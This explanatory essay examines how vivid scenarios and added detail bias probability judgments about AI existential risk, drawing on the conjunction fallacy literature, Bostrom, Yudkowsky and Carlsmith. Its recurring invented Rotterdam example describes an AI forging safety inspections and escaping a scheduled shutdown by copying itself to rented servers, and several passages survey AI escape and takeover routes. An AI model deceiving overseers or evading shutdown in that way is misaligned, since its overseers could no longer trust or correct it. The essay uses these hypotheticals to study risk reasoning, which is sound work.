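# How vivid examples and added detail affect judgments of AI risk

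## Where the worry comes from and what it claims

Existential risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. No such catastrophe has happened, so anyone who warns of one has to describe a hypothetical event. Some writers reason from general premises about capable machines and the goals people give them, others tell a story, and many do both. Psychologists have shown over about fifty years that the way someone describes an event can change how likely it seems, so it is reasonable to ask how these stories affect people's estimates of the risk.

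The same risk can take either form. Here it is as an abstract argument, meaning reasoning from general premises to a risk, without saying which events would bring it about:

A capable AI system may pursue a goal its makers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody interferes, so the system may resist correction. If it is capable enough, people may never get control back.

And here it is as a scenario, a specific sequence of events by which an outcome could come about (this one is invented):

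> In 2034 a freight company in Rotterdam hands its ships and warehouses to an AI system and tells it to cut delays. Two engineers find that the system has been forging safety inspections, and they schedule a shutdown for Friday night. The system reads the order, and by Saturday it is running on rented servers in three countries. Within a year it controls so much of the world's food supply that no government can ever risk switching it off.

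To compare the two, we can restate the argument's conclusion as an event in which, at some time this century, an AI system resists correction and people permanently lose control of it. That event cannot be less likely than the Rotterdam story, because it happens in every future where the story comes true. It could also happen in another year, in another industry, or without any engineer noticing. This is an instance of the conjunction rule, the theorem that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called it perhaps the most basic qualitative law of probability.

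Yet the Rotterdam story may well feel more likely, because it includes a cause, a discovery and a deadline, while the general statement only mentions a possibility. Judging "A and B" more probable than A alone is called the conjunction fallacy, and Tversky and Kahneman explained it by two mental shortcuts.

One shortcut is the availability heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how easily instances of it come to mind. It often works, because common things are generally easier to recall (Tversky and Kahneman 1973, *Availability*). It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes the instances easy to recall. For example, plenty of people can remember a film about an AI catastrophe, though no one has a real one to remember. The other shortcut is the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits one's picture of the person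 or process. A machine that calmly reads its own shutdown order fits a familiar picture of a dangerous AI, but an event that specific can fit the picture perfectly and still be rare.

Vividness is how concrete, emotionally striking and easy to picture a description is. It often comes with detail, but the two are different. Under the conjunction rule, adding a detail such as "in Rotterdam" can't raise an event's probability, because it narrows the event. The rule doesn't apply to retelling the same event in more gripping words, since that doesn't narrow it.

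Some readers will have had the opposite reaction to the Rotterdam story. They will have dismissed it as a film plot, and perhaps trusted the abstract argument a little less because it appeared alongside the story.

### How the worry entered writing on AI risk

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in a rough list of sudden disasters that might cause extinction. He described this risk first in general terms, as giving a superintelligence the wrong goals, and then with an example in which people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

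Late in the same paper, Bostrom wrote that if people's sense of which futures are realistic came from films, television and novels, they would overrate scenarios that make good stories and underrate dull ones. He called this good-story bias. His example of a dull scenario is humankind suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor civilization. That may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes repel robot warriors, but it would be no fun to watch, so few films show it and it seems far-fetched.

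Bostrom recommended shifting belief from dramatic scenarios to boring ones, without lowering the total probability. He thought this correction might even raise the estimated probability of existential risks as a group, presumably because the stories people know tend to end with humanity surviving. His argument was conditional, though, and he had no experiment to support it. He described the data on biases in risk estimation as ambiguous, and he warned that even firm findings about how people judge their personal risks would not easily apply to existential ones.

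Tversky and Kahneman had made a similar remark two decades earlier, that the representativeness heuristic generally favors outcomes that make good stories. In Bostrom's account, a scenario seems real because people have met it so often, which is close to availability, whereas in Tversky and Kahneman's it seems likely because its parts fit together, even to someone hearing it for the first time. People might therefore still overestimate the likelihood of a scenario that resembles no film, even though Bostrom's bias would not apply to it.

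Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was applying the conjunction fallacy to predictions about AI by 2006. In an email to a mailing list that May, *Re: Anti-singularity spam*, Yudkowsky (2006) quoted part of a book chapter he was writing and applied it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He wrote that a forecast that AI will be built by reverse-engineering the human brain has to be less probable than a forecast that AI will be built at all, and that Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* had "far, far too many details to be true". But he conceded that unless he showed a particular detail was wrong, one might as well say the same about a detailed physics textbook. Any long book probably contains at least one false statement, but the number of statements in it doesn't show whether its central claim is false.

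About two hours later, Loosemore (2006) objected in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* that a futurist who lists details may not mean to assert them all jointly. The details may be a cluster of likely contributing factors, or several partly independent lines of argument, and then it is a mistake to criticize the futurist for failing to conjoin their probabilities properly. Loosemore was right about some forecasts, but whether he was right about Kurzweil's depends on what Kurzweil meant to claim, which neither man could settle by probability theory.

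Yudkowsky (2007) gave the short public version of the case in *Burdensome Details*, a blog post of 20 September that told readers to feel every added detail as a burden on a story. The post does not mention AI. Its examples include a future war fought with nanotechnology and a theory that universes replicate. Its epigraph is a line from *The Mikado* about "corroborative detail", which Tversky and Kahneman had already used to make the same point about political scenarios.

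In the post, Yudkowsky argues that people average the plausibility of a story's parts when they should add up the implausibility. He measures implausibility in bits, each of which halves the probability. Suppose one claim about a president's plans has four bits of implausibility (a 1 in 16 chance) and another has one bit (1 in 2). If the claims are independent, together they have five bits, or a 1 in 32 chance. Someone who averages will find the pair more believable than the less likely claim on its own. Yudkowsky recommends taking the story apart and asking of each piece, "How do we know this detail?" A person who describes a slide into nanotechnological war after China rejects an arms agreement should be able to say why it will be China, and not just why a war is coming.

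The fullest version is Yudkowsky's book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. It was published in 2008 in a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, but the draft, Yudkowsky (2006), is more than a year older than the blog post. The chapter covers much more than detail, and its claims don't all support the same conclusion.

Detail can make a threat seem larger. For example, people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent nanotechnological warfare by China than for a defense against nanotechnological attack from any source, although the defense covers more cases. Detail can also make a reassurance seem stronger. "There is no need to worry, because of A, B, C, D and E" sounds solid, but the failure of any one of the five might kill everyone. Extinction is a disjunctive risk, meaning that it can happen by any of several routes, so it is at least as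 probable as the most likely route. People tend to underestimate such risks. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 52%, which is probably higher than most people would guess. Yudkowsky suggested that availability may also lead people to underrate extinction, because humanity has never experienced it, much as residents of flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can come.

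He also complained that journalists writing about AI kept citing the *Terminator* films. He thought the reporters did not believe the films but treated them as something that had happened once and might happen again. He called this error generalization from fictional evidence and cited Bostrom's good-story bias in a footnote. If the chapter is right about this and about extinction, people overrate the particular story and may also underrate the general danger, so it gives no grounds for discounting all warnings about AI.

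Neither man thought AI was safe. Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster, from all causes, below 25%. Yudkowsky wrote a second chapter for the 2008 volume, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*. When he asked for comments on the drafts, he advised anyone reading both to start with the one on biases. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that their institute aimed to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves and soon surpass human intelligence.

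The warnings about stories began as advice to people who were worried. They could also be used against people who weren't, because the chapter offers biases as possible reasons why so few people were doing anything about existential risks. Yudkowsky anticipated this. He cautioned that any true but uncomfortable idea will seem to match some psychological error, and he told readers to address an opponent's factual mistakes before diagnosing the opponent's biases. He also used himself as an example. He had once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018, and by 2008 this looked to him like "complete gibberish".

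A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), covering a talk that Yudkowsky gave in New York, called the conjunction fallacy a ridiculous example because "plausible" does not mean "probable". That is a fair point about English but a weaker objection to the psychology, since Tversky and Kahneman had found the same error in bets for real money that did not use the word "probability".

### Four claims that need different evidence

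In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky noted that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks existed yet, so he drew on general cognitive psychology. Anyone who wants to run such experiments has to decide what to test, because the claim that "vivid stories distort people's views of AI risk" can mean several things.

The worry can mean that vivid stories raise people's estimate of the whole risk. To test this, a researcher would give everyone the same abstract argument, add a scenario for a randomly chosen half, and ask both halves for the probability of the same outcome. The classic experiments on the conjunction fallacy show that people rate "A and B" as more probable than A, but not whether reading about B makes them overrate A. If the scenario did raise estimates, the higher ones might be better, because a detail can alert forecasters to a route they had failed to think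 of, as Nick Tarleton pointed out in a comment under Yudkowsky's post.

A different claim, central to good-story bias, is that stories shift belief toward one route to catastrophe at the expense of others. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Yudkowsky cites, made a similar complaint that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism and taking resources from emergency services that could respond to any disaster. Someone who reads the Rotterdam story might double the chance they give to runaway logistics systems, cut the chance they give to everything else, and end with the same total. A survey with a single question about AI catastrophe would miss this shift. Detecting it would require separate questions about several routes, along with one about the total.

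A scenario may also lower belief because it sounds like fiction. Yudkowsky thought that the phrase "end of the world" reminds people of myths, novels and movies, and that they then treat the subject as a matter of taste in stories. He presented this as an anecdotal observation. To test it, researchers would need to give people the same content in a plain form and a story-like form, and compare the spread of the answers as well as the average. The average may not move if a scenario convinces some readers and puts off as many others.

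The last claim is that stories help people grasp and remember the argument. Another commenter on the 2007 post, who signed as Richard, wrote that detailed futures usually mean "something like this will happen", and that many people cannot follow a general warning about reckless science without a story such as *Frankenstein*. He granted that some of them will then mistake the fictional details for the claim. Tversky and Kahneman also allowed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but called them highly misleading as the main tool for assessing probabilities. Probability estimates can't test this claim. Researchers have to ask people, preferably some weeks later, to explain the argument in their own words or apply it to a case that the story left out. A reader who remembers Rotterdam and the Friday deadline, but not why the system had a reason to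 resist, has not retained the argument.

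## What added detail should do to a probability

To say that a story distorts someone's estimate of a risk, we need to know what the story should have done to it. For added detail, the answer takes one line of algebra. Every future in which an event A happens either includes some further detail B or doesn't, so

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

By the conjunction rule, P(A and B) can't be larger than P(A), because probabilities are never negative. The two are equal if A never happens without B, so the short definition on the forum LessWrong, that an added detail always makes a claim "less probable", is slightly too strong.

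The probability that A and B both happen is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where P(B given A) is the probability of B if A happens. Each further detail multiplies the result by another factor. Suppose, very generously, that each of five steps of the Rotterdam story is 80% likely given the steps before it: the handover of the fleet, the forged inspections, the planned shutdown, the escape to other servers and the control of the food supply. The probability of the story so far is 80% after the first step, then 64%, 51%, 41% and finally 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

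If the steps are independent, the whole story is twice as likely to be false as true, even though no single step was doubtful. On average, four of the five steps should still come true. Someone who asks how much of the story will turn out right will therefore rate it much higher than someone who asks whether all of it will happen.

Multiplying the figures for each detail gives the story's probability only if each figure is conditional on the earlier details. If we know only that each of five details is 80% likely on its own, the story's probability could be anywhere from 0%, if exactly one detail fails in every possible future, to 80%, if the details always occur together. Adding a detail that follows from the earlier ones doesn't lower the story's probability. For example, a system that runs on rented servers also uses electricity.

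### One story and the whole risk

The 33% is the probability of one story. To get the probability of a catastrophe C, we have to add up all the routes to it. If R₁ to Rₙ are routes that don't overlap, and U stands for every route that nobody has listed, then

P(C) = P(R₁) + P(R₂) + … + P(Rₙ) + P(U).

Suppose ten listed routes have a probability of 1% each, and the unlisted routes add another 5%. Each listed route is then 99% likely not to happen, but the total risk is 15%. Proving that one of the listed routes is impossible lowers the total to about 14%.

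The routes in real lists usually overlap, so adding up their probabilities counts some futures twice. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) avoid this in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. They sort these events into five ordered categories by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches.

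They also wrote stories for the categories, because people who hear that AI could cause extinction tend to ask "But how?" In the story about unintended extinction, robots win legal rights, become the main producers and consumers, and cover farmland with solar panels until most people starve. In this story, humanoid robots become common from 2027, and debates about their rights spread by 2028 or 2029. If those dates turn out wrong, the story is false, but people could still die out as a side effect of machine industry in some other way.

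The five categories cover every possible case, but U comes back as soon as someone puts a number on one of them, because the number will reflect only the cases that person has thought of. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, made this point about a model that works in the opposite direction. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity could survive: AI never becomes extremely powerful because the science is too hard; it never does because humanity bans the research; it does, but its goals let us live; or it does, but we reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy us. In this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four fail.

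Dung argued that a list of ways humanity could be destroyed gives a lower bound on the risk, because it leaves some out, and that a list of ways humanity could survive gives an upper bound for the same reason. He thought the list of survival stories neglected one in which many powerful AI systems with bad goals keep one another in check. Adding "everything else" as a fifth story would complete the list, but nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what is in it.

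In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted that their figure is an upper bound but doubted that it is far too high. They compared their estimate to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You consider illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter, and although you may have missed something, it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on your list. The comparison is weak because we have seen people skip parties many times and know why they do it, whereas no one has yet seen what happens after AI becomes extremely powerful.

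Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much unlisted survival stories can matter. If each of the four listed stories has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Adding "other survival stories" at 50% lowers it to about 3.1%. If that category turns out to contain four separate stories, each given 50%, the chance falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unlisted stories any number, or even a range. His example supports the narrower conclusion that giving every unknown 50% is a bad method, since splitting the "other" category changed the answer eightfold without any evidence about AI.

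### When a story should raise an estimate

A reader who has already counted every route to an outcome should not raise the total probability after hearing a story about one of them. But most readers haven't counted every route, and a story may show them one they missed. Loosemore gave an example in his 2006 reply to Yudkowsky. People estimating the chance of a flood that drowns more than a thousand people somewhere in North America may never think of earthquakes as a cause. If a question mentions an earthquake, they can reasonably raise their estimate for floods.

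How much higher depends on how easily someone could have written the story if there were no such route. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a workable route to some catastrophe exists. If it does, a writer who looks for a plausible story about it will find one 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the writer will still come up with something plausible 60% of the time, because a story can skip over the step that would fail in reality. Imagine 100 such cases. In 20 there is a real route, and 18 of those produce a plausible story. In the other 80 there is none, and 48 produce a plausible story anyway. So 66 cases yield a story, and a real route lies behind 18 of them. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

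P(route given story) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%.

The story should raise the reader's probability from 20% to 27%. If writers could make a false route look plausible only 10% of the time, the same story should raise it to 69%. If they could do so 90% of the time, the story should not change it. In the first case, failing to find a story would be more informative than finding one, since the reader's probability should fall to about 6% if a competent writer searched and found none.

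Several stories together are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are rarely independent. Ten independent tests, each with the same 90% and 60% rates, would raise the reader's probability from 20% to above 93%. Ten stories should usually raise it less, because a writer who can cover a gap in one story can probably cover the same gap in the other nine, and readers mostly see the stories that worked. The 27% is the chance that a workable route exists, which is higher than the chance that anyone or anything will ever take it.

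### Carlsmith's six premises

Some writers estimate the risk from AI by breaking an argument into stages and multiplying their probabilities. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

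| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
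| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his numbers unstable and subjective. With low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. His six original figures multiply to about 5%, the same as six premises at 61% each, and raising each of those to only 68% would double the total to about 10%.

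The standard objection to this method comes from Yudkowsky, who had also warned about AI forecasts with too many details. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. In a Facebook post from that time, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky pointed out that Silver's method gave Trump a 25% chance of passing the last two, while his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

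One surprise proves little, and Yudkowsky granted that a low estimate in 2015 might not have been crazy. The 25% is better evidence, although traders in March knew by how much Trump had won and who had dropped out, as well as that he had passed four stages.

Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply stages make three mistakes, all of which can be checked against Carlsmith's report. The main one is to use probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier stages, or that are conditional but haven't been adjusted enough. Carlsmith's figures are explicitly conditional, but he admitted that it may be hard to imagine how much one would update if the earlier premises came true. For example, if AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage despite earlier warnings, we would have learned that governments and companies are worse at responding than we had hoped. It is hard to say whether Carlsmith's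 40% for the next premise fully allows for that.

People also forget that an outcome may not require every stage. According to Arbital's wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump won so many delegates that Silver's last stage, a fight at the convention, never took place. Carlsmith noted that someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in his second premise, and he called the product of his probabilities a lower bound. He thought adding a percentage point or two might cover such cases.

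Yudkowsky's other complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that people prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely. Someone who wrote down 60% six times without reading the report would get 4.7%. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be 4%. Their agreement is less impressive if six middling numbers will always land near there. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%, but this is a weak test of the complaint because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent between versions.

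A preference for middling numbers doesn't always push the answer down, though. If a story has five details that each deserve 10%, and a cautious reader gives each one 30%, the reader's product is about 1 in 400, when the true probability is 1 in 100,000. The preference makes the product too low only when the stages are in fact likely. Anyone who tells Carlsmith that 5% is too low for this reason therefore has to argue first that his premises are likelier than he thinks, which is an argument about AI.

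Yudkowsky advised people never to reason this way. His example of the mistake was programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied on his blog. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) treats Yudkowsky's post as a description of one way to get a predictive model wrong, and a commenter who had read the reply thought Kaufman hadn't made the mistakes Yudkowsky described. Another commenter reported that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. I side with the commenters on the method, because the equation is a theorem and a forecaster who avoids it still has to guess the overall probability in one go.

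### Many routes with premises in common

Other writers accept the conjunction rule but think it counts against optimism. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, granted critics' point that the usual story, in which a research group builds a human-level AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, has a lot of burdensome details. He responded by listing alternatives at each point. An AI system might escape, or its owners might release it to make money, or it might stay officially confined while a company follows all its advice. It might need to surpass humans at everything, or only at hacking or biological warfare. In one of his examples, companies and governments hand over one function after another until AI systems make all the decisions. In another, weak AI systems attack early because each expects a stronger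 rival to move first.

How far the total probability rises above that of the most likely route depends on what these routes have in common. Suppose four routes all require the same premise, which has a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, each route has an independent 40% chance of happening. The chance of at least one happening is 0.3 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or 26%. Adding more routes that require the premise can never raise the total above 30%. Someone who overlooks the shared premise and treats the four routes as independent, each with a 12% chance, will get 40%.

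Sotala's routes share premises. All of them need AI systems with dangerous capabilities, so they all fail if the science proves too hard. Several also need systems that try to gain power against their makers' wishes. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this worry depends on a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the claim that agents with very different goals will find it useful to acquire power. He argues that none of the leading defenses establishes a strong enough version. If he is right, the escape and early-attack routes both lose much of their support. The gradual handover depends less on the thesis, because people give the power away. A war between automated armies, one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, also depends less on it, because it begins with human governments.

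Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave a more pessimistic version. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because many things must all go right for humanity to survive. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of giving AI the right goals, the organization that builds it has to tell real solutions from fake ones, and the rest of the world has to give that organization enough time.

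Soares anticipated the reply that he was multiplying stages too, only with survival as the outcome instead of disaster. He conceded that the stages are correlated, since a civilization able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. Suppose three things have to go right and each has a 40% chance. If they are independent, we survive 6% of the time. But suppose there is a 20% chance that humanity is competent and gets each one right 90% of the time, and otherwise it gets each right only 27.5% of the time. Each still has a 40% chance overall, but we now survive 16% of the time. Soares accepted that adding problems to his list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about human competence, but he thought that chance was small.

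A commenter named titotal pointed out that the list omitted the premise that a rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended this premise in the comments by arguing that human intelligence is far from the limit of what is possible. That may be so, but the premise is a separate claim that needs its own probability, and nearly all of Soares's routes to ruin depend on it.

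Soares can reach the opposite answer from Cappelen and colleagues using the same numbers. Suppose four safeguards each have a 50% chance of working. The chance of ruin is 6.25% if any one of them is enough to save us, but 93.75% if we need all four. Whether the safeguards are substitutes or requirements matters far more than the exact percentages, and they may be partly both. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, on the EA Forum, notes that a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

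Safeguards can fail together as well. Grossi observes that people would probably use AI to oversee AI, so if we fail to give AI the right goals, some of our oversight methods will fail too. He raises the 6.25% to 9.4% to account for this, and then to 10.4% for a similar link between oversight and a research ban. His figures depend on splitting unknown probabilities evenly, an assumption he admits is controversial.

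### Readers who may not be making a mistake

The conjunction rule has so far been the standard for judging people's answers, but several critics argue that people who seem to break it are often answering a different question.

One of Tversky and Kahneman's problems describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Loosemore argued that in ordinary conversation, the plain "bank teller" next to the longer option suggests a bank teller who is *not* active in the movement. If, among women like Linda, 15 bank tellers are active in the movement for every 5 who are not, a person who reads the question this way is right to choose the longer option. Similarly, someone who sees "AI catastrophe" printed beside the Rotterdam story may take it to mean a catastrophe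 with no such cause.

This can't explain cases where different people see the two versions, because nobody can compare them. For those cases, Loosemore suggested that readers of the flood question had not thought of an earthquake. He said he was only showing that another explanation was possible, and that someone would have to test it. Even if he is right, the people who didn't think of earthquakes underestimated the chance of a flood.

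Readers may also confuse "A and B" with "A given B". Suppose people lose control of AI in 10% of all futures. In 5% of all futures, engineers catch a system forging inspections and order a shutdown, and people lose control in 60% of those. The story in which both happen has a probability of 3%. If asked for that probability, a reader might answer 60%, which is the correct probability of losing control if the engineers order a shutdown, and a sensible thing to wonder about while reading a story.

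Others read a story as "something like this will happen", as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested. They can reasonably give the Rotterdam story far more than its literal probability, since they are also counting versions set in Hamburg or in 2036. But the story still shouldn't be rated as more likely than the general claim, which covers all of those versions.

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, go further and argue that the rule doesn't apply to most everyday judgments. In their view, probability theory suits dice, where you learn nothing about the next roll from the last one, but in other situations people learn from what happens. For example, when the Bulgarian lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row in 2009, people doubted that the draw was random, so a government minister set up a commission to investigate.

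Maguire and colleagues therefore measure "subjective likelihood" by how little an event would surprise someone. They count an event as surprising if its description is much shorter than chance would lead us to expect. Twenty heads in a row is surprising because "print 20 Hs" describes it completely. On this measure, the coin tosses HHHHTT can be more likely than HHHH, because the two tails make the pattern look more ordinary. Maguire and colleagues prove that such cases always exist. Any long, ordinary-looking run of events must contain some short pattern that keeps recurring, and the recurrences alone look much less random than the whole run.

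The theorem is about surprise, though, and a person can learn from events without giving up the conjunction rule. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that a coin has two heads, and otherwise it is fair. The probability of four heads is then about 7.2%, and the probability of four heads followed by two tails is about 1.5%. Seeing four heads should make you more suspicious of the coin, as Maguire and colleagues want, but HHHHTT is still a worse bet than HHHH at the same odds. Their measure may well describe what people have in mind when a story feels likely. An AI catastrophe with no explanation would surprise us more than one that began with forged inspections in Rotterdam, because it would force us to revise more of what we believe. But someone deciding how much to spend on preventing AI catastrophes still needs to know how probable they are, including the ones that nobody could have explained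 beforehand.

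## Experiments on detail: the conjunction fallacy and unpacking

The classic experiments that most resemble AI scenarios are about floods and diplomacy. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. Half read about a massive flood somewhere in North America in which more than 1,000 people drown. The other half read about an earthquake in California that causes a flood in which more than 1,000 people drown. A California earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood, so the second group should have given lower estimates, but it gave higher ones.

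That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Both groups gave low estimates, but the average was more than three times as high when the question included the invasion.

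| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flood drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The averages are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating. People chose from nine answers ranging from "less than 0.01%" to "50% or more", so the exact ratios don't mean much, but all three differences were statistically significant.

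Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil item showed a smaller effect than the Poland item because anyone who imagines a big fall in oil consumption will think of high prices without being prompted. If so, an AI scenario should make the most difference to people who can't think of any way AI could cause a catastrophe, and little difference to people who have already read dozens of scenarios.

In all three comparisons, each person saw only one version of a question, so, as Yudkowsky noted in *Conjunction Fallacy*, the forecasters had no reason to think that the short version excluded an invasion. In *Burdensome Details*, he added that they should have been shocked by the word "and" and divided their estimates by at least four. Four is reasonable for Poland, because dividing by 3.4 would only have made the two averages equal, and relations could also have broken down without an invasion.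 But the flood item needed a factor of only 1.4 to equalize the averages, and Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had built their problems to produce errors, so these numbers don't establish a standard discount for detailed forecasts.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems involves a motive, which the Rotterdam system also has. It describes Mr. P., a secretive importer once convicted of smuggling, who is under police investigation. When the list of possible findings included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", 23% of students ranked the killing as more likely than drug addiction. When the list added the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself, and doesn't immediately come to mind when someone mentions the act. A shutdown order could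 have the same effect, because it explains why a freight system would copy itself to other servers, and many readers would not have thought of it.

### When people see both versions

In the Linda problem, by contrast, each person compares the two statements directly. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to follow the conjunction rule.

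Tversky and Kahneman asked new students to rate how likely each statement about Linda was from 1 to 9, and 82% rated "feminist bank teller" higher than "bank teller." When the plain statement included the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement," 57% still made the error. When students were asked which statement they would bet on for a chance of winning $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Students were also shown the correct argument, that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, alongside the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller, and 65% found the argument about resemblance more convincing. Only graduate students who had taken several statistics courses mostly got the rating task right, and 36% of them still made the error.

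Knowing the subject did not help much either. Tversky and Kahneman asked practicing physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. Partial paralysis is very unusual in such patients, and shortness of breath is typical. Physicians tended to rank the two together as more likely than paralysis. Over five problems of this kind, they made the error 91% of the time. Almost all of them (60 of 62) said they had understood that a patient with one listed symptom might have others too.

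The word "and" does not confuse people on its own. When Tversky and Kahneman removed Linda's description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the conjunction rule. Adding a detail also did not make a statement seem more likely when the detail clashed with the rest, as when a man who is bored by music plays jazz for a hobby.

Katya Tentori's review chapter, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, concludes that the original rates were somewhat too high because some people misread the options. Researchers have since added a third option, "bank teller and not a feminist", so that nobody needs to read "bank teller" that way. They have also reminded people that both events must happen for a bet to pay. The errors became less common, but a suitable scenario can still produce them in more than half of judgments. Someone who sees the Rotterdam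 story printed next to the general claim about losing control of AI therefore has a good chance of noticing that one includes the other, but many people will not.

### Why the longer version seems likelier

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the Linda result to representativeness. They asked 88 students how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, and 85% ranked her closest to an active feminist, then a feminist bank teller, then a bank teller. Other students ranked the groups by probability, and their rankings matched these almost perfectly. In *Typicality and reasoning fallacies*, Shafir, Smith and Osherson (1990) also had some people rate how typical a person was of a category and others rate how likely the person was to belong to it. The conjunctions that gained most in typicality also tended to gain most in judged probability.

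If this explains how people judge AI stories, a detail should raise their estimate of how likely the story is when it fits their picture of a dangerous machine. Their estimate would rise if they read that the system forges inspections, but not if they read that it loses control of the ships because somebody forgot to renew a software license, even if forgotten licenses are more common.

The Poland question doesn't describe a person or a machine, so Tversky and Kahneman explained it differently. People find it natural to ask how likely a break in relations would be *if* the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and the fairly high answer raises their estimate of both happening. To test the role of such links, they described a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey. They asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% of students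 wrongly chose the second. When the person over 55 was instead an unrelated Mr. G., which removed the link without changing the probability of either fact, the error rate fell to 29%.

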